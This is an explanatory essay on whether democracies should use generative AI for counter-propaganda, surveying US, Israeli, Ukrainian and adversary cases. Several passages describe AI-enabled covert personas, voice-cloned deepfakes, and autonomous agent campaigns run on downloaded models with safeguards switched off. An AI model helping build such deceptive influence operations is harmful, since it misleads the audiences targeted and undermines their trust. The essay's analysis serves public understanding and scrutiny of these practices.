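# Should democracies use generative AI for counter-messaging, and under what limits?

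## What is counter-messaging, and where does generative AI come in?

Counter-messaging, also called counter-propaganda, is communication by a government, or someone working for it, intended to answer, pre-empt or discredit hostile propaganda. It can be a single embassy post correcting a false story about a vaccine, or a months-long campaign of radio spots, videos and social media accounts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request, can now do much of this work, and democratic governments have begun to use it. People disagree about whether governments should do so, and within what limits, partly because the same software can translate a press release or fabricate a speech by a foreign president.

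A small campaign in Guatemala illustrates what counter-messaging involved before AI. In the summer of 2012, the US military was helping the country intercept drug shipments, and opponents were telling Guatemalans that the Americans had come to invade. A team of eight, made up of four soldiers, three Marines and a civilian analyst, developed five radio messages explaining that the two governments were working together against the traffickers. Several stations broadcast them, including one of the country's most popular. *Military Information Support Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 doctrine manual, presents the campaign as a success and reports less anti-American propaganda afterwards, but gives no figures.

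### Terms and agencies

Definitions of counter-messaging differ. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a think tank, uses the term only for truthful campaigns that compete with disinformation through stories and emotion instead of facts alone. Its example is a Polish video of refugees and other marginalised people baking bread, which did not rebut any rumour about migrants and drew more than a million views in a day. The SAUFEX Consortium's *Module* (2026), a training text, defines the term more broadly to include debunking and "prebunking", which means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. The broader definition is more useful for judging governments, because if counter-messaging is truthful by definition, nobody can ask whether a given piece of it is true.

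Fact-checking is related to counter-messaging, but counter-messaging often aims to change people's opinions. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, describes fact-checking as a journalistic practice that tests claims against neutral or unimpeachable sources, and adds that fact-checking, debunking and media literacy lessons do not aim to change anyone's opinions.

Propaganda is organised communication meant to shape a population's beliefs or behaviour for the sender's ends. In everyday speech the word implies lying, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses it more neutrally. In that sense, propaganda can be true, and a government's own speeches and press releases can count. The Pentagon adopted a negative definition in 2010, as FAS's *DoD “Clarifies” Doctrine on Psychological Operations* recorded at the time, then dropped it from the 2014 manual. Under the neutral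 definition, counter-messaging is itself propaganda, but that alone doesn't make a particular message objectionable.

Which agency does the work depends on how openly the government wants to speak. Foreign ministries, embassies and state-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America practise public diplomacy, a government's open communication with foreign publics. Military units run psychological operations, which the Joint Chiefs define as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, reasoning and ultimately behaviour. The official American name for these became military information support operations (MISO) in 2010. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restored the older name, PSYOP, in December 2025 with the Department of War memo *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). MISO still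 appears in older statutes and refers to the same activity. Intelligence services handle work that the government would deny sponsoring if it were exposed.

These borders are not firm. In spring 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American embassies to run campaigns against foreign propaganda and to align them with the Pentagon's psychological operations. The law professor Kate Klonick examines this instruction in *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (2026).

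### Who is speaking, is it true, and who is listening?

Three facts about a message therefore matter more than which agency sent it. The first is whether the audience can tell who is speaking. An attributed message comes openly from the government. A lightly attributed one discloses the government's role where few readers will look, such as a website's "About" page. A covert one hides that role. Under American doctrine, US forces may acknowledge a message at once, later, or never, depending on what the approved programme authorises.

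AI adds a second disclosure, whether a machine made the content, which is easily confused with the first. A post can carry a ministry's seal without disclosing that a model wrote it. The Pentagon, in a public affairs instruction reported by ExecutiveGov, asks staff to cite generative AI wherever they used it to create or edit visual material.

Messages also differ in accuracy. Disinformation is deliberately false, while misinformation is false by mistake. Generative AI can cause misinformation in a new way, because models sometimes produce made-up details, usually called hallucinations, and an official in a hurry may publish one in good faith. A message can also mislead by what it includes and leaves out, even if every statement in it is accurate.

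Whether a message is true and whether it discloses its source are separate questions. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway an audience, whether or not the content is true. By that definition, a government employee who poses as a local journalist is running an influence operation even if everything they post is accurate. The employee misleads the audience about the source, which people use to decide how far to trust the facts.

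The last fact is where the audience lives. Democracies generally give themselves more freedom to influence foreigners than their own citizens. In the United States, the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 became the best-known expression of that idea. The Joint Chiefs define psychological operations as aimed at foreign audiences. When the same units broadcast safety information at home after a natural disaster, the activity is called civil authority information support. This separation is harder to keep online. "Domestic spillover" is the term for what happens when a government's own citizens see messages it made for foreigners, or when officials turn the same tools on them. Elected politicians sometimes aim covert messages at their own voters. Goldstein and colleagues recount that in 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that posted polarising content about Brazilian politics and had links to lawmakers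 and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons.

### How a campaign comes together, and what AI can do at each step

A language model writes, summarises and translates text, while other generators produce images, speech and video. An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can search, post or send messages over many steps. Several agents can divide a job among themselves.

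In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues forecast how language models would change this kind of work. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and make campaigns larger, and they expected messages to become better suited to their audience and harder to detect. They called the exercise "inherently speculative" and had mainly malicious actors in mind, but cheaper writing helps any sender. One of the unknowns they listed was whether governments would agree among themselves not to use language models for propaganda.

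A campaign begins with studying the audience. Military planners want to know about its language, literacy, taboos and loyalties, and which groups can be influenced. Each subgroup needs its own research, which is expensive, and Carnegie gives this as a main reason tailored campaigns are hard to scale. Language models greatly reduce the reading time. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, described a State Department program that collected, translated and synthesised a million articles a day in over a hundred languages. The output may still miss things a local reader would catch. *US(AI)D*, Avdiu and Swain's account of an AI trial at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), points out that the models learn mainly from English-language text and inherit its assumptions.

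Next, staff choose the claim. They decide which themes to stress or avoid, and whether to answer at all, since rebutting a rumour that few people have heard can spread it. A model can list likely objections, propose alternative framings and guess at the next hostile story. It cannot verify a fact that only the government holds, such as where its aircraft were on a given night.

The savings from generative AI are most obvious in drafting. A language model can turn one approved text into fifty versions for different ages, dialects and platforms. An image generator can make the poster, and a video generator can create a synthetic presenter. AI can also make covert work harder to detect, because investigators often discover fake networks when accounts paste the same text, and a model can word every post differently.

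Translation comes next or happens at the same time. In the USAID trial, ChatGPT produced rough translations for human translators to check. Speech generators can also dub an ambassador, in her own voice, into a language she does not speak. This is ordinary dubbing if she agrees and the recording is clearly labeled, but it is forgery if she has not consented.

Under American doctrine, staff should pretest a message before release to check whether the audience understands it and accepts its argument. AI lets them prepare many variants for these tests at low cost. A model can also simulate readers, which is quicker than finding real ones, but a simulated Guatemalan fisherman is only as accurate as the text about Guatemalan fishermen that the model was trained on.

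The manual then requires approval, and the commander of the unit that wrote the series of messages signs first. The package then moves through a staffing chain to whichever level the Secretary of Defense has authorised, and production cannot start until it is approved. AI does little to speed up decisions that people must take responsibility for, so when drafting takes minutes, approval is likely to become the slowest part of the process, and staff will feel pressure to make it less thorough. The Joint Chiefs already wanted approval to be "uncomplicated" and rapid in 2014.

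Distribution can mean radio, television, text messages, leaflets, loudspeakers, conversation in a market or posts online. AI agents can schedule posts, place advertisements or operate several hundred accounts at once. But generating more text does not by itself give a ministry a larger audience, and Goldstein and colleagues list a means of distribution as a requirement separate from the model.

Generative AI changes replying more than any other step. The radio messages in Guatemala could not answer a listener who doubted them. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, a research summary from July 2025, argues that AI mostly multiplies what influence staff can already do and does not necessarily give them new capabilities. That seems right for drafting or media monitoring, but it fits replying less well, because no ministry could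 ever have staffed a million private conversations at once, each adapted to the person on the other end. Goldstein and colleagues had identified one-on-one chatbots as a possible new tactic. Experiments can test how far such conversations change minds.

The final step is measuring the result. One diplomatic communications team described in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) already uses AI tools from first brainstorm to final assessment, tracking sentiment and reach in near-real time. Both are easier to measure than whether a message changed what people believe. Carnegie cites a review of online counter-extremism projects in which "virtually all" the evaluations counted things like engagement and did not look at outcomes. Counting faster doesn't fix this, because measuring outcomes requires estimating what the audience would have believed without the message.

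AI agents can join these steps into a loop. One agent detects a rumour, another drafts the answer, a third posts it, and a fourth monitors the response and prompts a revision. The whole cycle could take an hour. A person will read the messages before the public does only if the designers built in a pause for review.

### Five kinds of use

Depending on what the sender discloses and what it fabricates, the same tools serve five quite different kinds of use.

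The most ordinary use of generative AI is to draft and translate attributed messages. USAID bought ChatGPT subscriptions in September 2024 and gave 82 of them to communications specialists in its missions. Users had to accept rules against entering anything sensitive. A specialist in Benin loaded the agency's style guide and a country strategy into her workspace, then used the tool to review partners' submissions and simplify complex language. Others used it to trim posts to fit character limits or to monitor the media. Avdiu and Swain, who started the trial, planned to run it for a year, but it ended after four months when USAID was dismantled. The specialists were publicising aid projects and rarely rebutting anyone, but these are the tasks a counter-messaging office would hand to AI first.

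A government can also let the public talk to a chatbot that is clearly labelled as a machine and as the government's own. For example, a foreign ministry might put one on its embassy's website to answer questions about a rumour that its sanctions have caused a bread shortage. The remaining risks are that the chatbot makes mistakes in the government's name, or that it is too persuasive for citizens to resist easily.

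AI-written articles on a lightly attributed site are a step further from openness. For example, a defence ministry might fund a regional news site in the local language, have a model write most of the articles, and disclose the funding only on the "About" page. The ministry can truthfully say that it disclosed its role, but a reader who follows a link from a group chat will almost certainly never learn of it.

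Covert personas are invented people. Beginning in 2020, the US military ran fake social media accounts in the Philippines to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines, and the operation continued for months into the Biden presidency. Reuters exposed it in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025), which does not mention any use of AI. With a language model, a few operators could run many more such accounts, and more convincingly. Fluent machine text also removes most of the language clues that expose false personas. Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators have identified such personas from a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, and even a backtick typed in place of an apostrophe.

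The fifth kind is the deepfake, which uses synthetic audio, images or video to show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. In March 2022 a crude video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. A democracy that copied the method might show an enemy general ordering a retreat. Unlike a persona, a deepfake uses a real person's identity, and its content is false as well as its source.

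Some practices fall between these kinds. In 2026, Rubio instructed embassies to recruit local influencers and community leaders to carry US-funded narratives, in ways that Klonick describes as designed to feel locally organic. The influencer is a real person and may sincerely agree with every word, but if an embassy's language model wrote the script, the audience is hearing a government text from a local person. A visible notice of who paid would bring the practice close to ordinary attributed messaging, while without one it is much closer to the covert persona.

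## How do democratic governments use it already?

Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, and much of it comes from the work of one investigative reporter and one academic. Other governments may do as much with less exposure. Reporters sometimes obtain American procurement documents, and American military news sites usually carry some disclosure, however small, that gives investigators a place to start. How far each project got also matters, because a command can request software that nobody ever builds, and a unit can build a tool for training without ever using it on a foreign audience.

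### What the Pentagon has asked for

The most ambitious request came from US Special Operations Command, which equips special forces across the armed services. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) described a list of technology that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. For military information support operations, the command wanted a contractor to supply AI agents, or a system of several language models with specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations". It said that online information moves too fast for service members to keep up with, and it wanted software that would let them "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". One stated purpose was to "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad, which goes well beyond answering hostile propaganda.

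Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told Biddle that the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework requires human oversight and decision-making for every AI capability. He also said that the command's internet operations comply with American law and policy and do not target the American public. Human oversight could mean that an officer reads every post before it goes out, or that an officer approves a campaign in the morning and agents run it until evening. Reviewing every post is hard to reconcile with a request for influence in real time, especially since military doctrine requires approval before staff even produce a message. Even if the command does not target Americans, they can still come across posts aimed at other people.

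The US Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the military's most secret missions, had earlier made a more explicit request for covert personas. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* reports that the command's 76-page list of desired technologies included software to generate "convincing online personas" for social media. Each persona was to look like a unique, recognisable human being, and neither people nor computers should be able to tell that it was fake.

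Commanders had been considering this for years. In 2020 General Richard Clarke, then head of Special Operations Command, said that information operations would need AI to understand how adversaries and populations think. These documents and remarks show what commanders wanted, but they don't show that a contractor delivered such a system or that troops have used one.

### What units have bought and built

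RAND's July 2025 study helps explain why the requests far exceed known use. It found no Pentagon-wide plan for generative AI in influence work and little investment in it. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops equipment for unconventional conflict, commissioned the study. The researchers interviewed 18 specialists from the Pentagon, companies and government research organisations, and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence units, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*.

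RAND found that units were buying tools piecemeal. Some paid for commercial tools out of their operating budgets because the approval chain is shorter. RAND says this encourages different units to buy the same thing, often on contracts they must renew every year. Users lacked training and could not always tell who was allowed to do what. Units were acquiring the tools before the Pentagon had settled how to use them, and RAND recommended, among other things, that it write guidelines for using AI-generated output in influence work.

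The study had a few dozen participants, mostly from the organisations that would use the software, so it gives some evidence of what users want but cannot show how common AI is across the force. The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) quotes the full study at length. Many of the wishes are mundane: faster translation of technical manuals, software that runs on a laptop without an internet connection, and a chatbot that resembles a target audience so that staff can test messages on it. Another was voice cloning, which the researchers wrote a tactical team could use if it "may want to mimic an enemy commander" to persuade troops to surrender. They also warned that AI could magnify the damage from a bad decision, for instance by influencing the wrong audience or harming civilians.

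By April 2024, the US Army had built a voice cloner called Ghost Machine. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) describes a demonstration that month by an instructor in psychological operations, who gave only his first name, Achilles. The tool needs 30 seconds to a minute of someone's recorded speech on a powerful computer, and somewhat more on a weaker one. The user types a message, and the software reads it out in the copied voice. In one example, a fictional Chinese commander told his troops to surrender. One contract engineer designed the tool in about six weeks, using commercially available AI models and an open-source interface.

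Achilles, a native Spanish speaker, could vouch for the tool's Spanish translations but not its Chinese ones. An operator who relies on it for a language he doesn't speak would be broadcasting words he can't check, and a mistranslated instruction in a surrender appeal could get someone shot.

Ghost Machine was a classroom aid in 2024, and two years later the Army was testing a system of the same name in the field. Soldier Systems Daily's *The Invisible Front*, an account by an Army captain, describes a rugged, portable system that soldiers of the 7th Psychological Operations Battalion tested during an exercise with the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A photograph in DVIDS's *The Invisible Front*, on the Pentagon's media site, dates the exercise to March 2026. Soldiers typed a script, and within minutes the system translated it and produced a recording that sounded like a native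 speaker. It could also make simple images. The captain does not mention cloning a real person's voice.

That omission matters because the tool produces a deepfake only if it imitates a real person. The Army demonstrated and publicised the tool, so there is firm evidence that it exists. But its only recorded audiences are trainees and soldiers playing the enemy, and nobody has shown that it would work on real audiences.

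### News sites with a disclosure at the bottom

AI-generated content has reached real foreign audiences through websites that look like independent news outlets. Two of them, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, began publishing in 2023 and also have English editions. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) traced them to US government funding. On both sites, an "About" link at the bottom of the page leads to a statement that the publisher is "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government", with no agency named. Their Instagram accounts had no such disclosure, although the platform's rules require labels on state media.

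There is substantial but circumstantial evidence that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, is behind the sites. The Intercept found that they have the same design features and identically worded disclosures as older sites that had named the command as their sponsor. Pishtaz News followed only three accounts on X, two of which belonged to Central Command. Many of Al-Fassel's posts were tagged with the location of a Florida town near the command's headquarters. Neither the command nor the Pentagon answered requests for comment.

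AI's contribution to these two sites seems modest. Two specialists in synthetic media told The Intercept that the man reading the headlines in a January 2026 Al-Fassel video was probably not real. One of them noticed that he almost never blinked. Another video showed an AI-generated picture of a futuristic Gaza, with captions promising billions in foreign investment. Who or what writes the articles is unknown. Some articles misled readers in ways that require no AI, for example by calling Yemen's Houthi movement "crippled" the day before it launched cruise missiles at Israel.

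In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) followed the technical traces further and confirmed a network of seven such sites. The sites published in languages including Russian, Ukrainian, Korean and Tagalog, and shared software and internal version numbers. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that ran an earlier generation of Pentagon news sites, was buying Google ads for all seven. The purchases tie the company to the network's advertising, but DiResta notes that they do not prove who gave the orders or controlled the content.

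DiResta also found that the sites had few followers but many views on X. Pishtaz News had 132 followers, yet the network's posts had gathered more than 67 million views. The Latin American site Entorno Diario accounted for over 56 million of them, while its English-language counterpart posted similar material and got 2,426. DiResta infers that the operators bought the views, because the numbers jumped into the millions and then fell almost to zero. A paid view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the 67 million total reflects how much the operators spent.

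Entorno Diario's articles were mostly accurate. DiResta checked 42 of them, with help from two language models, and found one major factual error, which confused a Colombian gang with a Mexican cartel. The slant came from how the editors selected and arranged material. About 70 per cent of the articles she recovered mentioned China, and none seemed to show its role in the region favourably. One piece linked the murder of a woman in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. Both the murder and the delay were real, but the editors made the connection themselves. About a third of the articles came from the news agency Agence France-Presse, and named journalists signed just over half. A government can evidently run this kind of operation without much generative AI.

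Some suspicious readers asked Grok, the AI assistant built into X, to check Entorno Diario's claims. They did this about 31 times, and Grok assessed each claim on its merits. In the replies DiResta reviewed, it never mentioned that the American government was paying for the site. Across the whole network, she found only one user who had correctly identified the funder. One reader of Al-Fassel suspected propaganda but blamed Israel. The sample is small and includes only people curious enough to reply, but it is the best available evidence, and it suggests that a disclosure on an "About" page informs almost nobody.

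### La Tilde

More of what readers see is AI-generated at La Tilde, a site for Latin American readers that went into development in early 2026. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America*, found that the site publishes in Spanish and English and runs personal finance advice alongside praise for American military operations. One article admired the "Coordination, Timing and Precision at an Unprecedented Scale" of the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and cited information that the site described as exclusive. A small link at the bottom of the page leads to a disclosure worded identically to the one on Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News.

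The evidence of machine production is nearly conclusive for the images and weaker for the articles. At least one image's file name contained part of the prompt used to make it, a rendering of the White House lacked several columns, and a newspaper in the promotional video carried a gibberish headline. Biddle ran the articles through Pangram, a service that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and got multiple hits. Such detectors sometimes flag human writing, so a hit on any one article is weak evidence. Several hits on a site with no bylines and no named staff are more persuasive, though they don't show how much a person edited the text afterwards.

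It is clearer who is responsible for La Tilde than for the Middle Eastern sites. A defence official told Biddle that it is a messaging platform for Special Operations Command South, which conducts special forces missions in Latin America. When asked about this, the command's spokesman sent back the text of the site's "About" page and declined to say more. US Southern Command, which oversees American forces in the region, denied funding or operating the site. The official's account and this denial could both be true if Special Operations Command South runs the site on its own budget.

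La Tilde still looked unfinished in June 2026, so it was too early to judge its effect. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the plan was to build an audience with generic articles and then slip in the propaganda. He said "the content is lazy, the AI is bad". His criticism applies to one badly made site, and a better model with a careful editor would leave far fewer clues. But La Tilde shows that the savings from AI can tempt an office into publishing material that nobody seems to have checked, under a disclosure that commits the whole United States government.

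### The State Department's cable

On 30 March 2026, The Guardian revealed a cable with Rubio's orders to US embassies and consulates (Gedeon, 2026, *US directs embassies to team up against foreign 'hostility'*). He gave them five goals: counter hostile messages, expand access to information, expose what adversaries are doing, elevate local voices friendly to American interests, and tell "America's story".

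Some of this is ordinary public diplomacy. FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a supportive analysis by a Washington think tank, notes that the State Department had worked with local influencers against Islamic State and that psychological operations troops have supported embassies for decades. It gives an example of how the department could help a friendly influencer: sharing that person's posts from an official account, where everyone can see the connection. The locally organic messaging that Klonick describes could hide that connection.

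The reported text of the cable says little about AI. In *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*, Satter (2026) reports that Rubio suggested using unspecified AI tools, together with X's Community Notes, to promote trustworthy information and expose fakes. By that account, the tools are meant to help staff find and rebut falsehoods, and nothing suggests that Rubio told embassies to generate personas or videos. The instruction to coordinate with the Pentagon's psychological operations could matter more for AI, because those units are asking for agents and testing Ghost Machine. The cable did not explain what the coordination would involve. Satter recalls that military teams went ahead with the campaign against Chinese vaccines despite objections from State Department officials.

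Community Notes lets X users attach corrections to a post, and a note appears only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Uren (2026), in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, doubts that it is well suited to countering foreign propaganda. The notes correct individual claims but do not expose the campaign behind them, and an organised group can block a note by making raters appear divided. The State Department had also closed its office for countering foreign propaganda a year earlier, which left embassies to investigate campaigns themselves.

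Community Notes can flag American messages too. X users had added a note to at least one promoted post from Entorno Diario, calling it misleading. They blamed bot farms run by defenders of a government and did not identify the actual sponsor, which is the weakness Uren describes.

### Israel and Ukraine

The clearest case of a covert AI campaign probably sponsored by a democracy comes from outside the United States. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network it called PRISONBREAK, made up of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to rise against their government. The accounts dated from 2023 but posted almost entirely from January 2025 onwards, and some of the posts coincided with Israel's bombing of Iran that June. During the strike on Tehran's Evin Prison, the network posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison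 gate, which some news outlets mistook for real footage.

After weighing the alternatives, the Citizen Lab judged that the evidence best fitted an Israeli government agency, or a subcontractor working under close Israeli supervision. It did not claim to have proof and could not say which agency. Timing is a large part of the case, since material prepared for a strike implies that someone knew it was coming. Some posts reached tens of thousands of views, but genuine engagement seemed limited, and there is no sign that the campaign moved anyone to revolt.

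In an earlier case, OpenAI reported in 2024 that the Israeli firm STOIC had used OpenAI's tools to write articles and comments for fake accounts (Michigan Public, 2024).

Ukraine's foreign ministry, by contrast, introduced a synthetic spokesperson for consular news, Victoria Shi, in May 2024 and announced from the start that she was artificial. Her face and voice came from the singer Rosalie Nombre, who took part in the project. Ministry staff write and check her statements, and AI generates only the presenter. Each video carries a QR code linking to the official text, which helps viewers spot forgeries. This precaution is sensible because a synthetic official spokesperson is an easy target for forgers. There is no comparable evidence on whether viewers trust her more or less than a human official. Consular announcements are also an easier test than answering Russian propaganda would be.

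### Where the cases fall

Sorted by what the sender discloses and fabricates, the cases cover most of the range from labelled messages to deepfakes.

| Case | How far it has got | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria Shi | In public use since 2024 | Attributed message with a disclosed synthetic presenter |
| State Department cable | Ordered in March 2026 | Attributed, or close to a covert persona if influencers hide the arrangement |
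| Al-Fassel, Pishtaz News and sister sites | In public use since 2023 | Lightly attributed articles, with some AI video and images |
| La Tilde | In public use in 2026, unfinished | Lightly attributed articles, with AI images and probably AI text |
| PRISONBREAK | In public use, mostly from 2025 | Covert personas spreading fabricated footage |
| Special operations wish lists | Requested | Covert personas in one list; agents with no stated rule on disclosure in the other |
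| Ghost Machine | Built, then tested in exercises | Translation aid, or deepfake when it copies a real commander |

Two of these examples don't fit neatly into one category. The Evin video fabricated an event but didn't impersonate a real person, so it isn't strictly a deepfake, though it deceived viewers about the facts just as a deepfake would. A ban only on impersonating real people would not have covered it. The agents that Special Operations Command wants could be used in any of the five ways, from translating embassy statements to running a thousand fake Iranian personas, and the command's promise of human oversight would apply equally to both.

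## What are the arguments for and against?

Advocates of AI counter-messaging often have open rebuttal in mind, while opponents are usually thinking of fake accounts and forged videos. Both sides then apply their arguments to every kind of use, even those the arguments don't fit.

### Rivals already use AI

The most familiar argument in favour is that hostile governments use generative AI to run influence campaigns faster and on a larger scale than people could alone. On this view, a democracy that responds manually will fall behind, so democracies should automate too. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, made the first claim when he told reporters in August 2025 of a speed and scale "that we've never seen before". Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes him and cites leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using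 generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Rivals use generative AI for influence operations. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes nine such operations. Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude to write doctrine manuals, design personas and compile databases of targets, work that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used it to write daily material for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded, and to draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

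Some campaigns need even fewer people. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents that opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts on their own. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, usually with the safeguards switched off. The campaigns were crude. The report relies on security researchers and anonymous American officials.

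Researchers disagree about how rivals use the extra capacity AI gives them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of content production. Two Six Technologies, a company that analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, reports that these accounts use AI more to look human and reach new audiences in translation than to flood the platform. The two findings may describe different operators.

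The evidence that this output reaches people is much weaker. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites, and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic placed the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads. But the operation in the Central African Republic reached Category 4, and a radio station broadcast its material every day.

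OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two further cases. A Russian group ran a research centre on relations between India and Latin America, and its local researchers apparently didn't know who employed them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the group also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and that some of its false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. In Peru, the operators said they had posed as education officials and told schools to hold events mentioning Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press.

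A rival's confidence in its own propaganda is poor evidence that the propaganda works. OpenAI rated one Russian influence operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that some of these reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events the group had nothing to do with.

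The Iranian case allows a closer comparison because the same operators tried two methods. They polished long articles with ChatGPT and pitched them to editors under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. The articles reached Category 4 and the comments Category 2. OpenAI has likewise found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that get into real media outlets tend to spread further than those that rely on fake accounts.

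These reports miss operations run on downloaded models because an AI company can see only its own customers' activity. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or novel. Some operations had little reach partly because the company banned their accounts before they could build an audience. The Breakout Scale measures spread, and a story can spread widely without changing anyone's opinion.

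*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) distinguishes between the output of foreign campaigns and their influence, which the argument from rivals also needs to do. Generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of these campaigns, but whether they influence public opinion remains uncertain. Brandt is similarly cautious in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, which examined a fake Russian-run institute with an elaborate website and modest reach. She judged that AI was accelerating foreign operations without wholly revolutionising them. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about Iran.

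Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, say that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. They were introducing a Clemson University study that tracked invented stories about President Zelensky from social media into Google searches. If they are right, these operations can succeed without persuading anyone. But a government that automatically rebuts every such story may keep people talking about it.

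### Would answering in kind help?

Even a successful Russian campaign would not show that a democracy should copy it, because Russia and democracies usually want different things. A state that wants people to distrust everyone can gain from a fake account even after somebody exposes it, because the exposure gives people another reason for distrust. A democracy trying to convince people that a vaccine works, or that their ballot is secret, needs them to believe a specific true statement, and exposing a fake account makes that harder.

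The 2026 cases also suggest that a government should invest first in its own channels for reaching people, because the operations that spread furthest used news outlets, radio and paid staff. A democracy can do this openly through a broadcaster such as Voice of America. In the Washington Examiner's *How America can fight back against enemy propaganda* (2026), Ivana Stradner and Max Lesser, who want American diplomats to go on the offensive, call the administration's attempt to shut such broadcasts self-defeating.

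Nor does stopping a hostile operation always require a message. OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts and published what they had found.

People can also fear influence operations more than the evidence warrants. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported officials' concern that rivals would use AI to plan large campaigns against the November elections, although it wasn't clear that rivals were doing so. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies, told the Lawfare podcast that collective fear of influence operations creates a feedback loop, and he linked that fear to the number of contractors in the business. If a democracy hires contractors to match a threat nobody has measured, it may enlarge the market for influence operations.

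The argument that democracies should use AI because their rivals do holds up only for monitoring, translation and investigation. Rivals can now produce more than human staff can read, which justifies better reading tools but does very little to justify fake personas.

### Speed, silence, truth and force

A related argument for using AI is speed. False stories spread within hours, in languages an embassy's staff may not speak. AI can draft and translate an answer in minutes at little cost, so whoever automates will be heard first. US Special Operations Command reasoned this way when it asked for AI agents, and the CSIS commentary *Channeling Augustus* takes the Roman emperor as a model because he timed and targeted his messages well.

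The French agency worked quickly and cheaply in 20 languages but still found almost no audience. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, distribution. A government that rushes can also publish mistakes under its own name. AI translation still helps a ministry that already has an audience, provided someone who speaks the language checks the text.

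Other advocates argue that governments should answer hostile propaganda because it can damage a country's interests, and an audience that hears only one side has little reason to doubt it. Lesser and Kellie McSween, writing for FDD, give the example of Niger. Russian campaigns there stirred up anti-American feeling, and Niger ended its military agreement with the United States, which lost a base that had cost $280 million.

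Niger is a weaker example than it looks, because the country also had a coup in 2023 and Lesser and McSween say only that Russian operations "helped create the conditions" for the break. It is hard to know what an American reply would have changed. Diplomats can also answer openly in their own words, without AI, as the French foreign ministry does on FrenchResponse, its often sarcastic X account. Stradner and Lesser suggest publicising how the Russian military extorts its wounded soldiers. Governments could do this without hiding the source, though they would need good evidence.

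The argument from truth is simpler. If a government would be entitled to publish a true statement written by an official, it is not wrong to publish the same statement written by a machine. The USAID trial rested on this assumption, which is hard to fault for a press release that a competent person has checked.

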